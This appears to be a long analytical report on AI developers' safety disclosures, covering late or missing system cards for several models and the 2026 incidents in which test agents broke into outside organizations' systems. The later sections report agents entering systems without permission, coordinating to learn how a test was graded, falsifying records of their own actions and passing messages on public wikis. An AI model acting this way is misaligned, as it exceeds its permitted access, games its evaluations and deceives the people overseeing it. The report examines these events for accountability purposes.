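These motives help explain which topics developers cover. The table shows how many of the 186 release reports scored zero on each topic, and how many third-party results the study found.

| Topic | Release reports scoring 0 | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and other sensitive content | 93 | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 100 | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 109 | 154 |
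| Worse performance for some groups | 121 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 | 465 |
| Privacy | 154 | 162 |
| Labor conditions | 171 | 0 |

Toxic content is a problem customers can see. A bank doesn't want its chatbot to insult people, so a good test result helps the developer sell the model. Testing is also fairly cheap, because software can rate thousands of answers, though it makes mistakes. If a developer discloses nothing, outsiders will probably test its model anyway.

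The developer gets no such benefit from disclosing labor conditions. The chatbot works the same for the bank no matter how much the people who labeled its training data were paid. Publishing their pay could embarrass the developer, and outsiders can't discover it by testing the model.

Reuel and colleagues attribute the gap in labor reporting partly to a lack of reliable methods. That explanation is less convincing for labor than for privacy, where it is hard to measure how much personal information a model has memorized. A company needs no new method to report how many people it hired, where and at what wage. One of Google's releases earned a 3 on labor, so developers can report on it in detail.

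Some companies may lack the staff to run these evaluations. An interviewee at a nonprofit gave this reason, and others complained that most of the topics had no good tests. Outsiders who publish usable tests could make reporting easier for these companies without pressuring them.

### What only the developer can disclose

Outsiders can measure how a model behaves, but they can't reliably reconstruct how the developer made it. Only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, who labeled it, what the project cost and what equipment it used. Even the developer may need information from suppliers. To work out a model's emissions, it has to know where the computing took place, because the source of electricity varies by location. But one interviewee said that some computing providers won't disclose even a data center's zip code.

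Outside studies were therefore weakest on these topics. Third-party results on financial cost averaged only 1.0 for each of Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. On environmental cost, the study found 18 third-party results for Google's models and none for Anthropic's, and Anthropic had reported nothing on this itself.

More outside testing would not fill these gaps, but asking developers directly might. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's request in 2024 led developers to disclose some facts about data workers.

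### Do outside tests replace developers' own reports?

In theory, an outside test could lead a developer to report more, because it shows readers what the developer left out, or less, because someone else has already done the work. Evidence from listed companies suggests that outside coverage can partly replace voluntary disclosure.

The comparison between topics gives some support to the first possibility. Developers report most often on toxic content, which outsiders test most, and least often on labor, which outsiders do not test at all. But both groups may choose toxic content because it is easy to test and many people care about it, without either group influencing the other.

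The trend in bias reporting seems to support the second possibility. Developers' reports became less detailed even though outsiders had published hundreds of results on bias. One company interviewee said developers hesitate to highlight risks, and Reuel and colleagues see this hesitation as a reason universities and nonprofits do so much of this work. But if developers cut back because of the political climate, they would have done so even without outside tests.

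In Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues found that reporting by the developer alone was much rarer on safety benchmarks (0.8%) than on agentic ones (15.1%), which test whether a model can carry out multi-step tasks. Developers may be leaving safety benchmarks to outsiders, or outsiders may have started reporting on them because developers were not going to.

An outside study of a released model also can't influence the report that came with it, only a later addition or the report on the next model. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-3.5 without a report and published results on fairness a year and a half later. Google and Mistral took roughly six to eighteen months to publish environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large. Such delays would be expected if outside studies had prompted the disclosures, but the study doesn't investigate why the companies published when they did.

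Outsiders also tend to test well-known models, mostly American and Chinese ones. The developers of those models may report more because they have more staff and larger customers, so comparing heavily tested models with rarely tested ones would not isolate the effect of testing. Developers may also have moved their effort from bias to biological and cyber risks. That shift would appear in the study as a decline, even if total safety reporting had increased.

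The researchers have released their data, which list the developer, topic and year of each result. Someone could use them to check whether developers' next reports changed more on topics that outsiders had tested than on topics that outsiders had not. The answer would be convincing only if outsiders had chosen topics for reasons unrelated to what developers were about to publish. A group of evaluators could ensure this by choosing topics at random for each new model and telling the developers which ones were chosen.

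## Models released without a safety report: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Outsiders need weeks or months to test a released model, but a reporter can check on launch day whether it has a system card. In 2025 the business magazine *Fortune* reported that three major models lacked one: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 4. All three companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and Google and OpenAI had also made promises to the White House, but no law required a card at the time. Google published a card about three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI published one about six weeks after releasing Grok 4, but OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1.

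### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" on March 25, 2025, and advertised it as its most capable model yet. When *Fortune* asked about the missing safety report, Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, replied on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". It did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. *Fortune* ran the story, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), on April 9, when Google had still published neither the report nor the model cards.

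Google had released a six-page model card by April 17, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and complained that it left out important results, such as what happened when testers tried to get instructions for biological weapons from the model. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as long and drew similar criticism that month.

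Bankston thought that Google had either not finished its safety tests or decided to hold back the results until it offered the model to all its users. Google's April 2 statement suggests that it had run some tests, but "pre-release testing" could mean much less than a full set of safety tests.

Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It said it would publish a more detailed report once per model family, when the final version became available to everyone. Whether Google was late depends on whether a preview counts as a release. Google's reading is hard to defend for a model it was already offering widely to American college students, since people can misuse a preview as easily as a final version. Google still uses the distinction to explain why its *Model cards* page has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, saying in a note that it released that model only as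 an experiment.

Google published the longer report in late June, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. It would probably have done so even without press coverage, because publishing fitted its stated policy and by April 17 it had already promised the report. The report was fuller than the model card, but Google's account of its chemical and biological tests still met few of the STREAM criteria.

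The April card is harder to explain. Google had said that cards were coming, but only after *Fortune* asked, and almost any company would give that answer. Google's list of cards also gives dates of April 10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and April 15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both older models. These may be revision dates, so they don't prove that Google was catching up on missing cards. If it was, it published the Flash-Lite card only a day after the *Fortune* story and had probably begun work on it before then. The coverage is unlikely to have done more than bring forward a thin document by about ten weeks.

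Sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind on August 29 of breaking the Seoul commitments. In an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI, they asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests.

Google told *Fortune* that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But it told *TIME* magazine that the institute had received the model only after its release. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other testers.

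This answer is better evidence of outside influence than either of Google's reports. Reporters had asked in April about government testing and got no reply. After the lawmakers complained about the same omission, Google supplied the information, although no law required it to tell the public. The answer was also unflattering, because the institute had received the model after launch, too late to affect the decision to release it. But Google gave the information to journalists, and did not agree to a timetable for future reports in the statements they quoted.

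### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have considered the model unsafe to release. Without a report, readers could not tell whether GPT-4.1 crossed that level.

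OpenAI's position has some merit. The White House commitment covered only models more powerful than the best already available. OpenAI also released o3 and o4-mini with a safety report the same week as GPT-4.1. If those stronger models stayed within OpenAI's limits, GPT-4.1 probably did too.

But a model that is weaker on many benchmarks may be stronger on others, and capability is a poor guide to how readily a model refuses dangerous requests. Bankston made a related point about Google's plan to report once per model family, saying that a version adapted for coding, for example, can behave very differently from the original. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing a page of scores on its usual tests for dangerous capabilities.

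Press coverage does not seem to have persuaded OpenAI to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. In late August, Nolan still cited it as a model for which the company had refused to publish one. But the pressure was fairly light, since *Fortune* gave GPT-4.1 only a paragraph in articles about Google, so OpenAI's refusal doesn't show that a sustained campaign would have failed.

OpenAI also had a plausible innocent explanation for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report, which gave readers less reason to treat the omission as bad news. Google could hardly have used the same explanation after promoting Gemini 2.5 Pro as its best model.

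### Grok 4 and xAI's first card

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in the second week of July 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) covered the launch on July 10. A week later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had published no safety tests for this model or earlier versions. xAI did not respond when she asked whether a system card existed or would follow.

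Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's lack of reporting "reckless". He asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, so he has an interest in making xAI look bad. But he also knows what a safety report normally contains, and he asked questions that such a report could answer.

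Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. His reply probably made it harder for xAI to stay silent, because readers could no longer explain its silence by a lack of tests.

xAI reacted much faster to complaints about things users could see. When an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler that month, the company apologized. When Grok 4 turned out to search for Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI changed the model's instructions and published the details. Nolan was able to report both responses in her July 17 article. Saying nothing would not have hidden behavior that anyone could reproduce, whereas nobody outside could see the results of xAI's safety tests.

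On August 20, xAI published its first model card, and it released a risk management framework at about the same time. The framework is weak evidence that criticism worked, because xAI had issued a draft about six months earlier and promised an update within three months. The update was already overdue when Marks complained.

The card is better evidence that criticism led to disclosure, since xAI had never published one and had not publicly signaled that it would. But xAI faced other pressures besides criticism of the missing card. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect on August 2, and after the Hitler episode the company had strong reason to look more responsible. The criticism probably contributed, though nobody outside xAI can say how much.

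### What the first card and framework were worth

In the Grok 4 card, xAI acknowledged that the model was strong in biology and chemistry and said it relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. It reported that Grok 4 answered no more than about 1% of harmful questions in chat but complied with 14% of requests in AgentHarm, a test of whether models will carry out malicious tasks for users. It also said that outside testing had found the model less capable than a human professional at carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish.

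Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, found both documents disappointing. He objected to the card mainly because xAI relied on its safeguards without having skilled attackers test them. In the days after the card came out, Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for instructions on making a nerve agent, and began to refuse only later. He suspected xAI's set of harmful questions was unrealistically easy to recognize.

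AI Lab Watch also noticed that xAI had edited the card. The first version named the UK's AI Security Institute as the outside cyber tester. Within two days, xAI removed the name but kept the conclusion and the card's original date. xAI may have had an innocent reason, but readers of the new version could not tell who had done the testing.

The framework's main safeguard against loss of control was a limit on dishonesty. xAI said it would release a model only if the model lied in less than half the cases on a benchmark called MASK. In one MASK item, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers then ask the same question without assigning the role. If the model's answers differ, they count the first as a lie.

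Stein-Perlman argued that MASK has little to do with the risk of losing control of a model. It measures whether a model will lie when pressured to, while the worry about loss of control is that a model might secretly pursue its own aims. Such a model could also recognize the test and behave well. Even if MASK were a good measure, he thought a limit of 50% was far too lenient.

xAI exceeded even that limit almost immediately. About a week after publishing the framework, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which lied in 71.9% of cases according to its own model card. xAI argued in the card that the result was not a serious concern, because the model was less capable than Grok 4 and was meant for coding. The framework made no such exception. The Information reported the breach about a month later, after AI Lab Watch had pointed it out, and quoted Stein-Perlman's complaint that xAI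 was trying to violate its policy "quietly".

That complaint is only half right, since xAI published the figure but did not acknowledge that it broke the company's own rule. Outsiders could catch the breach because xAI had published both a numerical limit and a test result, so even a poorly chosen limit helped them judge how seriously the company took its policy. If xAI had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", nobody could have shown a breach.

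### xAI's later cards

xAI kept publishing cards. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated November 17, it reused the refusal test from Grok 4, which makes the two models easier to compare but carries over any weakness in the questions.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), an eight-page document dated April 7, is probably the best of the later cards. xAI reported results without safeguards and, for biology and chemistry, compared them with human scores. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4.20 scored 54%, about the same as Grok 4, while the human baseline was 22%. xAI also ran an automated audit for behavior such as sabotage and published some unfavorable findings. When the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, the model complied in 32% of cases, up from 16% for Grok 4.

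The Grok 4.20 card still has gaps. Outside evaluators tested an early version, but xAI did not name them or report what they found. Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the requests in AgentHarm, about twice the share xAI had reported for Grok 4, but this is one of the few results the card lists without an older score for comparison. xAI also wrote that the model did worse than humans on a set of gene-cloning problems, although its table shows 67% for the model and 60% for humans. The card seems to have come out after the release, since xAI noted in it that the model was already available in its apps.

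By the time of the next major release, SpaceX had bought xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI. The company launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). A newsletter post, *Model Drop*, noted that the model had no model card at launch. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14, six days later.

California's SB 53, which requires a transparency report at release, had been in force for six months. SpaceXAI was probably late, unless it had published the required information elsewhere. The delay was much shorter than the six weeks for Grok 4, but xAI's delay in 2025 broke only a voluntary promise.

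Complaints about the missing card probably didn't prompt SpaceXAI to publish it. The company could hardly have run and written up dozens of tests in six days, so it must already have been preparing the card. It also had another deadline, since CNA reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* that SpaceXAI expected to offer the model in the European Union in mid-July, which is when the card came out.

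The card shows signs of haste. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, the first version ranked Grok 4.5 ahead of two competitors. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scored zero because it refused the tasks. Six days later, SpaceXAI issued a revision that used Anthropic's own figure of 78.1% for Opus 4.8 and added two stronger models. These changes moved Grok 4.5 from first place to third. The revision also introduced what looks like a copying error. On a search test, the scores for Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 fell from about 85% to 38.4% and 40.7%, which are exactly their scores on an unrelated test a page earlier.

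A more serious change concerns how SpaceXAI described its tests of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge. In the first version, it said it had run them with safeguards on. In the revision, it said it had used no safeguards, but the scores stayed the same (90.9% for biology and 87.3% for chemistry). One of the two descriptions must be wrong, and readers need to know which to tell whether the scores measure what the model can answer without safeguards or what it will tell an ordinary user.

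The revised card is 28 pages, more than three times as long as the one for Grok 4.20, but in some ways it is less informative. SpaceXAI states that the card's main purpose is to describe the model's capabilities. Coding, engineering, office work and similar tests take up 14 pages, compared with eight for cyber, biological and other safety results. The card no longer includes the sabotage audit or the manipulation test, and it doesn't describe any safety testing by outsiders. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, well above Grok 4.20, but this time the card gives no human score for comparison. SpaceXAI describes the model's dangerous knowledge as "sub-threshold" without saying what the threshold is.

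The dishonesty results are also hard to compare. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases on MASK and Grok 4.20 in 27%, while SpaceXAI reports only 0.67% for Grok 4.5. But the company had changed the grading so that a model openly playing a role no longer counts as lying. The change is reasonable, given questions like the one about mammoths, but without a score for an older model under the new grading, nobody can tell how much of the improvement is real. SpaceXAI also now treats the result as an indicator, whereas in August 2025 it was a condition of release.

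Grok 4.6 had a model card on the day it was released. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, the date the company gives for Grok 4.6's European release in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). SpaceXAI revised the card five days later and listed the changes, which included corrected results for cyber misuse, self-harm and dishonesty. This was a clear improvement on its handling of the Grok 4 card, which it edited without announcing the change. However, the company dropped a measure of political and other bias on which Grok 4.5 had scored 20.4%.

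The table compares the three releases of 2025 with xAI's later ones.

| Model | Days from release to first document | First document | What it disclosed about dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | About 23 | Six-page model card | Little, with key safety results missing |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No report | None | Nothing |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | About 41 | Model card | Strong in biology and chemistry; weaker than a professional at cyberattacks |
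| Grok 4.20, by April 2026 | Apparently some time after release | Eight-page system card | Scores without safeguards, many with a human baseline |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 6 | Model card, 28 pages once revised | Scores for biology, chemistry and hacking, but no stated threshold |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 0 | Model card of about 40 pages | Sections on the same areas, with more biology and cyber tests |

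xAI's cards have therefore become prompter and much longer since 2025, while the amount a reader can learn about risk rose until Grok 4.20 and then fell in several respects. Someone who counted pages would have seen steady progress.

### Google and OpenAI since 2025

Google launched its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, on November 18, 2025, and published its model card no later than that day, which is the date Google DeepMind gives for the card's latest version. This promptness is modest evidence that the criticism had a lasting effect, because SB 53 was not yet in force and the risk reports due under the European rules go to regulators, not the public. But Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 seven weeks earlier, so Google may have started to comply early.

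Google's documents on Gemini 4 Argon in 2026 were far longer than the six pages it had published on Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. By 2026, the law required a public report, so the documents' existence is little evidence that the press influenced Google. Their length is more informative, because Google could have complied with summaries. The lawmakers' request for a definition of deployment still matters, because Google can avoid its own reporting policy by calling a release experimental.

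OpenAI's record is more mixed. It published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late in early 2025, but it published the o3 card on time that April, in the same week that *Fortune* reported its refusal to publish one for GPT-4.1. That story therefore can't be why OpenAI publishes cards promptly for its leading models. Its cards also still don't cover every version. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, and critics have complained about this.

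Since California's SB 53 took effect, watchdogs have accused OpenAI of breaking the law as well as its own safety commitments. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February that one group thought the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had violated those commitments. If the group is right, OpenAI could face millions of dollars in fines. In 2025, the worst that Google, xAI or OpenAI risked by releasing a model without a safety report was bad publicity.

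The complaints have also become more specific. OpenAI published a long system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it began to release the model. Eleven days later, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that, according to a watchdog called the Midas Project, OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so. A thin document is less likely to satisfy a request for a particular assessment than a request for a system card. The watchdog's influence is also harder to measure in this case, because if OpenAI does publish the assessment, it may do so to avoid a fine.

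## Disclosures of AI agents' break-ins in summer 2026

A missing incident report is much harder to notice than a missing system card, because outsiders usually don't know an incident happened. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. Each company first acknowledged this after a victim, a rival or a reporter had raised the subject.

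### When the companies knew and whom they told

The first disclosure came from a victim, Hugging Face. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that the company had detected an intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. The company did not know whose model was responsible. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and was still checking whether the attacker had reached customer data.

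OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on July 19 led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials on July 20. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, and the companies realized they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21.

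OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it had linked the attack to itself, but that is weak evidence of what it would have done if Hugging Face had kept quiet. The attack was already public, and Hugging Face had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation, so Hugging Face would probably have identified OpenAI before long.

When OpenAI "knew" also depends on what counts as knowing. One of its teams saw agents with forbidden internet access around May 26, and alerts on June 27 and July 5 revealed more misconduct inside OpenAI's own systems. After the June alert, the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The public first heard about the May events about ten weeks later, when OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security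 conference on August 5.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives clearer dates. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23, in response to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified two of the three affected organizations on July 27 but could not reach the third, and it published its account on July 30. Neither of the two it reached had noticed the intrusion, so Anthropic could probably have kept its name out of the news for some time.

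Meta said far less. It confirmed the incident after The Information broke the story from unnamed sources, in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates the confirmation to Wednesday, August 5, so Fortune (2026) must be wrong to date the scoop to a Thursday. One of Mann's sources said that the model had made changes to the victim's internal systems. On NPR, Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Meta told the BBC that it would publish more once it had established the facts (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*).

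Google took the longest to disclose its model's break-ins. In *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) records that Gemini broke into three companies in May and that Google knew by July. Google confirmed this on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. It said the break-ins had not warranted disclosure because the model did no harm and stopped each time it recognized a real company's systems. Anthropic had applied a different standard, since one of the three incidents it published in July also ended when the model realized that its target was real.

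The hardest case to date is the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's agents reportedly broke in during June, and the Australian government learned of it on September 10, two weeks after OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face. It is unclear when OpenAI found out, so the delay could reflect slow detection or slow disclosure. On October 6, Willison quoted a report from the Australian parliament in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company had since added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately.

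| Break-in | Event | Company knew | Those affected told | Public learned | From knowing to publication | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, reporting as the victim | July 11–13 | Week of July 13 | – | July 16 | 3 days at most | Nobody |
| OpenAI at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | 1 day | Victim |
| Anthropic at three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27 (two of three) | July 30 | 6 days | Rival's disclosure |
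| Meta at one company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August 5 | Unclear | Press |
| Google at three companies | May | July | Unclear | September 18 | 7 to 11 weeks | Press |
| OpenAI at the Medicare portal | June | Unclear | September 10 | By October 6 | Unclear | Unclear |

Of the companies in the table, only the victim published without being prompted. The table makes OpenAI and Anthropic look slightly quicker to disclose than they were, because it counts from the day a company found its incidents, which is later if the company is slow to look. Anthropic published six days after it found its incidents, but roughly three to four months after the first one happened.

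Legal requirements explain little of this disclosure. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a reportable "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They doubt that the Hugging Face attack met all of these conditions, especially the last. California also keeps incident reports confidential, so the law did not oblige any developer to tell the public.

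### Did one disclosure make silence costly?

In unraveling, each company that discloses makes the remaining companies' silence look worse. Anthropic's disclosure fits this only in part, because Anthropic didn't know about the incidents until OpenAI's post prompted it to look, and so had not been withholding anything. OpenAI's disclosure mainly led to the discovery of new information, much as a customer's questionnaire can lead a supplier to measure its emissions for the first time.

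Once Anthropic had the information, it had a good reason to publish, because its news was better than OpenAI's. Its post listed the differences: Anthropic had found the incidents itself, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and its newest model had stopped when it recognized what it was doing. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had already notified the victims, any of which could have gone to the press.

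Google's conduct fits the theory less well. Its incidents, as Google described them, sound the mildest, so it should have gained by publishing once its rivals had admitted to worse. Instead it said nothing about them through August and half of September. Readers had no particular reason to treat its silence as a sign of a break-in, because developers with no incidents also say nothing.

Developers that find no break-ins could publish how many test runs they checked, which would make it harder for other developers to hide theirs. Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs to find its three incidents. If several companies had published a figure like that and reported no break-ins, readers would have started to wonder whether the companies that published nothing were hiding some.

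The disclosures may also have clustered for a reason unrelated to reputation. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved the same outside testing company, Irregular, and so did one of two that OpenAI disclosed on August 5. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27 and named it publicly three days later. Irregular may have checked its other customers' tests and alerted them, and any reporter who read Anthropic's post would have known to ask who those customers were. Several incidents would then have come out in the same weeks even if no developer cared how it compared with its rivals.

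The other incident that OpenAI described on August 5 took place at the UK's AI Security Institute. Agents that the institute was testing made unauthorized attempts against real people and organizations between July 25 and 28. The attempts failed and the institute knew of no harm, but it still published a report by August 5. Google's standard would not have required disclosure. The institute may have used a lower threshold because it has no product to sell.

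Rivals' disclosures thus led at least one developer to search its records, and they probably helped reporters ask better questions. Reporters made it harder for Meta and Google to stay silent. OpenAI's openness soon brought it demands for information from both houses of Congress, while Meta's short statement gave its critics much less to examine. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

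### OpenAI's report and the outside investigation

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published a joint report on how the agents behaved. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the joint report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's report is best on chronology and the company's response. In it, OpenAI answers several questions that Arnold and Llerena listed in July, including how it detected the attack, how quickly it told those affected, and whether it had seen anything similar before. The last answer was embarrassing, and OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

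Outside questions may have influenced the report's contents, but they probably weren't why OpenAI wrote it. OpenAI had promised more details in its first post on July 21, and on July 29 it announced both the technical report and the outside investigation. Representative Casar's office (2026) seems to have written to OpenAI after that announcement, because its letter also covers an incident caused by a misconfiguration, like those Anthropic disclosed on July 30. The office asked OpenAI to publish the logs and answer detailed questions by August 24, two days before the reports came out.

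The outsiders had unusually good access in some respects and narrow access in others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Their analysis used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

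OpenAI chose the dates and questions for the investigation, and it could remove any non-public information except the basic scope and terms of the work. It let the investigators quote 30 raw extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had contained more than 100. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported what METR said in July a thorough investigation would need. Of those things, METR got the transcripts and the interviews, but it could not run the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. How the behavior arose in training was out of scope.

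One part of the process is good evidence that outsiders can improve a disclosure. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts selected by keyword. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data, then noted in a second draft that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and, within weeks, provided a far more comprehensive set of transcripts, though no law required it to.

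The joint report by METR and Redwood should trouble readers who worry about models fooling their overseers more than OpenAI's post of July 21 did. OpenAI had described models so focused on a test that they broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with each other, that about 700 of them had joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was graded. They also found that some agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* shows that at least one commentator changed his mind about the incident.

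The evidence of falsified records also matters legally, because the legal definition includes deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena had written that outsiders could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Even with this evidence, it would still be uncertain whether the condition about catastrophic risk was met.

METR's report describes weaknesses in its own investigation. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also admit that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgments about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.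 The report states who paid, who set the terms and who reviewed the text. Staufer and colleagues had scored earlier evaluation reports for their Audit Cards and given METR's zero for that kind of information.

Neither report does much to verify the other. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreed scope of METR's work excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation. Readers therefore have independent evidence about what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings and the repairs.

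Critics focused on the terms. In a September 9 letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited *The New York Times* as saying that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. The single week is about right, since nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later, but the period formally in scope began on June 26. Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, objected that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

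### What came out in the autumn

Researchers without special access soon found more. In early September, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks leaving each other messages on public wikis. Senator Blumenthal's office put the number of posts at nearly 20,000. A week later, three of the four reported an undisclosed May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The researchers could read the wikis without OpenAI's permission, and no agreement restricted which dates they could examine.

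These findings don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's July 28 statement that its review so far had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. But they show how much a reader could miss by relying on the two August reports, which concentrate on one incident. The findings also prompted the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to search its records. In early October it announced that it had found edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents. Willison dates the first edits to about May 12, almost five months before the announcement.

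Anthropic published another post on October 9 about what its agents had done on other organizations' websites, but it did not name the sites. *The New York Times* learned from two sources that one belonged to the US State Department, where the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, which the department did not process. As with Meta, the company disclosed the event, but the press reported the detail many readers would care about most.

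The Senate also began to look into the break-ins, as TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reported in September. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on September 30, according to METR's list of updates. The Senate can subpoena the records that METR could only request, including those on the questions OpenAI kept out of scope.

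## Government and corporate buyers

Buyers can refuse to sign a contract until a developer answers their questions, though they cannot subpoena its records as the Senate can. The best evidence on what buyers learn this way comes from American cities and counties. In 2023 a group of state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which gives companies that sell AI to governments the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 completed forms in *Disclosure or Marketing?* and found that vendors explained what their products were for much better than how they had built or tested them.

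### What vendors wrote

Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used the FactSheet. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms. Vendors normally have to submit one to join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition mainly checks whether the form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate.

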